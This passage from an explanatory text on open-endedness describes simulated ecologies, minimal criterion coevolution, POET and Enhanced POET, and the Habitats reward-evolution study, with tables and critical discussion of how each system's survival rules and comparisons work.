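| World | Agents | Share of actions that were attacks | Kills per attack | Average population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | Sighted | 1.5% | 0.73 | 63,198 |
| 1024 × 1024 | Blind | 6.5% | 0.24 | 22,788 |
| 512 × 512 | Sighted | 1.5% | 0.75 | 16,345 |
| 512 × 512 | Blind | 4.5% | 0.38 | 7,323 |
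| 256 × 256 | Sighted | 1.4% | 0.76 | 4,213 |
| 256 × 256 | Blind | 2.1% | 0.69 | 2,473 |

Sighted agents attacked less often but hit more reliably, which Bejjani and colleagues interpret as specialised predation. The evidence is indirect because the figures show kills rather than meals. In some runs blind agents also killed efficiently, apparently because they had crowded together and one attack could hit several. Any agent could attack any other, so the experiment can't show an arms race between separate populations of predators and prey.

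A clearer result came from worlds that had a beach and did not allow agents to attack. Agents that wandered inland often died of thirst and left their biomass there, so the sea gradually ran out of biomass. Most populations without a compass died out. With a compass, some agents evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to the water. This behaviour appeared in all 12 runs on the three largest maps, but in only five of eight on the two smallest.

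World size affected survival even when the total number of agents was the same. Bejjani and colleagues compared four large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area and starting number of agents. All four large populations learned to forage inland and survived, while many of the small ones died out. The researchers suggest that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves more time for alternatives to develop.

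Nobody scored these agents, but the designers' rules had much the same effect as terms in a fitness function. The designers never rewarded violence, yet the amount of damage an attack did largely determined how much violence evolved. When they halved that damage, so that one blow no longer killed, agents attacked less often and less effectively, and the population grew.

### Training scores and competition in Neuroevolution Arena

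Ge and Cheng recorded an ordinary fitness score while their cells competed for space, which makes it possible to check whether the score predicts success against opponents. A living cell's fitness was

lifetime + 10 × number of births + 0.5 × energy/100

After training, they saved the weights of a high-scoring cell from each run, froze them and let copies compete in a new world. The network with the larger population over the whole match won. The table gives the results for the smaller of two network designs. Each entry in the last column combines five opponents with three training runs.

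| How the network changed during training | Recorded fitness | Comparisons won out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution only | 149,957 | 11 |
| Evolution in the first layer, reinforcement learning in the rest | 335,371 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning in all layers, with selection | 299,081 | 9 |

The networks with the lowest fitness won most often, possibly because the fitness formula rewards long lives, while the competition counted cells. Cells whose networks changed only through evolution lived for 29 steps on average, less than half as long as the others, but their populations were larger. But with the larger network design, evolution alone won only two of 15 comparisons.

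Three of the six kinds of network formed a loop, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by two runs to one. This single loop is no evidence of rock-paper-scissors cycling, because six competitors can form 20 groups of three, and about five of them would form loops if coin tosses decided every winner.

Ge and Cheng also tried to measure the networks without opponents. They killed 97% of each of 54 populations and checked whether it grew back to 5,000 cells within 1,000 steps. None did, so all scored zero. An outside test can show progress that relative fitness doesn't, but only if some of the networks can pass it.

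### Rules of minimal survival

Networks that compete at Go can only get better at Go, however long they compete. One way round this limit is to evolve the problems along with the networks. In 2017 Brant and Stanley did this with mazes and the networks that solved them, using a method they called minimal criterion coevolution. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. There was no score to maximise. Over a single run the mazes became more complicated and the networks kept evolving to solve them.

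*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) points out two weaknesses in the rule. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve the maze better. The program also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to with a little training. Harder mazes therefore arise only by drift.

### How POET pairs terrains with walkers

POET addresses both weaknesses by training a separate walker for each terrain. Each walker is a simulated two-legged body controlled by a network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and four outputs. A terrain's genome sets the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps, the height and number of its steps, and its roughness. The run starts with one flat terrain and one random network, then repeats the following procedure.

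1. **New terrains.** If a terrain's walker scores at least 200, the terrain can reproduce. The program makes up to 512 altered copies of such terrains, for example with gaps that are 0.4 units wider.
2. **Admission.** Each new terrain inherits its parent's walker. The program keeps the terrain only if this walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. The general method then favours terrains that are unlike earlier ones. In the experiments, if too many qualified, those with lower scores had priority.
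3. **Training.** Evolution strategies improve every walker on its own terrain.
4. **Transfer.** The program regularly tries each walker on the other terrains, both as it is and after one step of training. If it beats the walker already there, a copy takes over.
5. **Retirement.** When there are more than 20 terrains, the oldest ones leave.

The admission rule rejects a terrain as too hard if the inherited walker scores 20 and as too easy if it scores 320. Since a walker needs 230 points to solve a terrain, the rule admits many that no walker can solve yet and relies on training to raise the score to 230.

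POET still uses a hand-written fitness function for the walkers. At each time step a walker receives

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor force)

or −100 if it falls, which ends the trial. So what evolves is the ground under the walkers, while the objective of crossing it quickly, upright and without wasting energy stays the same for the whole run.

### POET compared with direct training

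Wang and colleagues took five difficult terrains that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one with evolution strategies. They made five attempts per terrain, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best score on any terrain was 39.6, far below the 230 points needed to count as solved. Typically a walker moved forward to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because a fall lost it 100 points and standing still lost it none. The scoring was deceptive, since a walker that learned to jump would have scored far more.

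A stronger comparison used staged training, which started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards a terrain that POET had solved. This often worked for the easiest group of target terrains but failed on the two harder groups.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from terrains that POET had already solved, much as Woolley and Stanley chose pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had already bred. They also gave the staged method only as many training steps as POET had used on the line leading to each target, although POET was training up to 20 walkers at once and did most of its training outside that line. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The experiment shows that POET solved terrains that staged training along one path could not, but it doesn't show that POET needs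 less computation to solve a given terrain.

The evidence for transfer is better, because the team could switch it off and leave everything else the same. In three runs without transfer, POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest group. In one case where transfer helped, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET made a copy of the terrain with small stumps, where the same walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat ground, where it reached 349 points with further training. The crouching walker had reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

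About half of all attempts to replace a walker succeeded, but this probably overstates how often transfer helped, because a newcomer only had to win one comparison and scores vary by luck. A later version, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), required a newcomer to beat the best of the current walker's five latest scores, both before and after a step of training.

### Comparing terrains by how they rank walkers

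The 2019 program tested whether two terrains were different by comparing the settings in their genomes. That test works only for terrains described by those settings, and it counts a slightly higher stump as new even if the change makes no difference to any walker. *Enhanced POET* instead compares how the same walkers rank on two terrains. Suppose three walkers score as follows.

| Walker | Flat ground | Low stumps | High stumps |
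|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 240 | 60 |
| B | 260 | 200 | 90 |
| C, which walks with one leg raised | 230 | 180 | 170 |

The program first limits very low and very high scores, so that it ignores differences between walkers that all fail or all succeed easily. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. Flat ground gives A, B and C the values (0.5, 0, −0.5). Low stumps give the same values, so the distance between the two terrains is zero and the stumps add nothing new. High stumps give (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which is √(1² + 0² + 1²) = 1.41 away from flat ground. A terrain's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, as in novelty search.

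The new measure needs no list of obstacles, so engineers could use it for tasks other than walking. It does need a score to rank the walkers, and here that score is still hand-written. Wang and colleagues expected the original terrain settings to run out of new terrains eventually, however good the algorithm was, so they also replaced those settings with CPPNs, which can generate ground of any shape. They call the result "a definitive demonstration of open-endedness", but no finite run can establish that.

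### Habitats: evolving the reward

In POET, the task on every terrain is to reach the other end. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, keeps the environment fixed and evolves the objective instead. Each member of the population pairs a reward program, a short piece of Python code that awards points at every step, with a policy, the controller trained to earn those points.

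Evolution acts only on the reward programs. The policies learn from scratch by reinforcement learning for each new reward and stay frozen afterwards. In one of the four test environments, the policy is a table with a value for every action in every situation rather than a neural network.

After training, the program runs every policy under every reward. The following scores are invented, for a simulated running body and three rewards.

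| | Run fast | Take long strides | Jump on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to run fast | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| Policy trained to take long strides | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Policy trained to jump | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Random movements | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A pair of a reward and a policy survives if the policy scores higher on that reward than every other policy and higher than random movements. The running pair survives with a score of 80, and the jumping pair with 30. On the reward for long strides, the striding policy scores 6 and random movements score 4, but the running policy scores 10. The striding pair is therefore eliminated, and its reward is lost only because another policy happened to satisfy it better.

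Rewards use different scales, so the program rescales each column, with 0 for the lowest policy and 1 for the highest.

| | Run fast | Take long strides | Jump on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Striding policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Jumping policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bolouri and colleagues calculate two numbers from this matrix. Specialist quality is the average of the diagonal, here (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83. Behavioural diversity is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of rows, where θ is the angle between the two rows. The running and striding rows point in the same direction, so the value for that pair is 0. The jumping row is at right angles to both, so the other two pairs each have a value of 1, and the average is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

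Both numbers are relative, like a win rate. A policy scores 1 on the diagonal whenever it is the best in the current population at its own reward, even if it is not very good. Specialist quality therefore largely reflects how many pairs survive.

A language model called the Planner then reads the matrix and both numbers, decides how many new rewards to make, chooses up to three parents for each, and describes the intended change in words. Another language model, the Mutator, writes the code. If the code fails a test run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

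### More varied policies, judged by whose standard?

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler methods in four environments, with three runs each. Direct Mutation passes surviving rewards to the Mutator without a Planner. Independent Generation writes each new reward without reference to earlier ones. The table gives the diversity of the final populations.

| Environment | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
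|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging playing cards | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper, a body with one leg | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah, a running body | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats' final populations were about 1.8 times as diverse as Direct Mutation's and 2.5 times as diverse as Independent Generation's, with slightly higher specialist quality than either. On Cheetah, Habitats produced policies that crawled, jumped on the spot and galloped backwards.

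These ratios are hard to interpret. Each method measures diversity with the rewards it produced, so the three columns don't share a scale. The Planner also receives the diversity figure, with instructions that describe anything below 0.3 as a risk of stagnation, while the other two methods don't use the figure to plan new rewards. The comparison therefore partly reflects a language model following instructions to raise the figure.

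A fairer test used ten card tasks the team had fixed before evolution began, such as sorting cards or collecting three of a kind. The team drew 15 policies at random from each method's final population and froze them. For each task, they trained a chooser to pick one of the 15 to act at each step. They compared the results with those of an ordinary policy trained directly on the task for 20,000 episodes. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means the two did equally well.

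| Episodes of training for the chooser | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

At 10,000 episodes, the Habitats library had higher average scores than the ordinary policy on three tasks, the same on five and lower on two. The library was therefore useful for tasks that weren't used to evolve it, though the figures leave out the computation used to evolve it. Its final lead over Direct Mutation is only five percentage points, which is the effect of turning one tie into a win across ten tasks. All ten tasks used the card environment, so there is no similar evidence for the walking bodies.

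Some of the language models' ideas came from the descriptions people gave them. Bolouri and colleagues write that the behaviours arose without a target, but their description of Cheetah lists running backwards as a possible goal, and the paper's showcase is backward galloping. The card description likewise suggests arranging cards in patterns and matching values, though many of the evolved card games went well beyond these hints, for example by requiring three prime numbers with the highest in the middle. The results also depended on the choice of model. Final diversity in the card environment was 62% higher with a stronger model than with the standard one.

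### What people still have to specify

People still have to specify success when they use these methods. The table shows what they chose in four of the systems.

| System | Rule for survival | Space of possible tasks | Measure of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ecology | Gather enough to reproduce before dying | Fixed terrains, resources, sensors and actions | None |
| Minimal criterion coevolution | Solve a maze, or have a network solve it | Mazes | None |
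| POET | The inherited walker scores 50 to 300 | Gaps, stumps, steps and roughness; later any shape of ground | Terrain settings; later the ranking of walkers |
| Habitats | Best policy on its own reward, and better than random | Python programs that read a simulator's measurements | Angle between rows of the matrix |

The ecology and the mazes show that a measure of difference is optional, but every system still has a rule for survival and a space of tasks. Genesis also depended on thresholds and selection rules that Sharma chose.

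These choices still require less from a designer than a full specification would. Gomez and Miikkulainen had to specify every stage of their hunting task in order, whereas POET's designers only had to specify what makes a terrain suitable for the current walkers. As in Chromaria, a survival rule also means that designers don't have to rank discoveries in advance, and POET's rule adjusts automatically as the walkers improve.

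The survival rule is loose enough to admit worthless results too. In Habitats, a reward of one point for every step without movement would probably survive for many generations, because its policy would learn to stand still, random movements would score badly, and policies that run or jump would not outscore it. The rule checks that a behaviour is learnable and that no other policy does it better, but not that anyone would want it. The Mutator's instructions call for "interesting and diverse behaviors", which leaves a language model to decide what is worth wanting, with the weaknesses that such judges showed in the rebuilt Picbreeder.

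In the ecology, people judged the results afterwards. Bejjani and colleagues credit their 3D viewer and other measuring tools with revealing behaviour, such as the inland foraging, that was not obvious from single numbers. To count how often this foraging evolved, they defined it as a fall of at least 10% in the biomass lying on dry land. This definition played no part in selection, and they could write it because they knew which behaviour they wanted to count.
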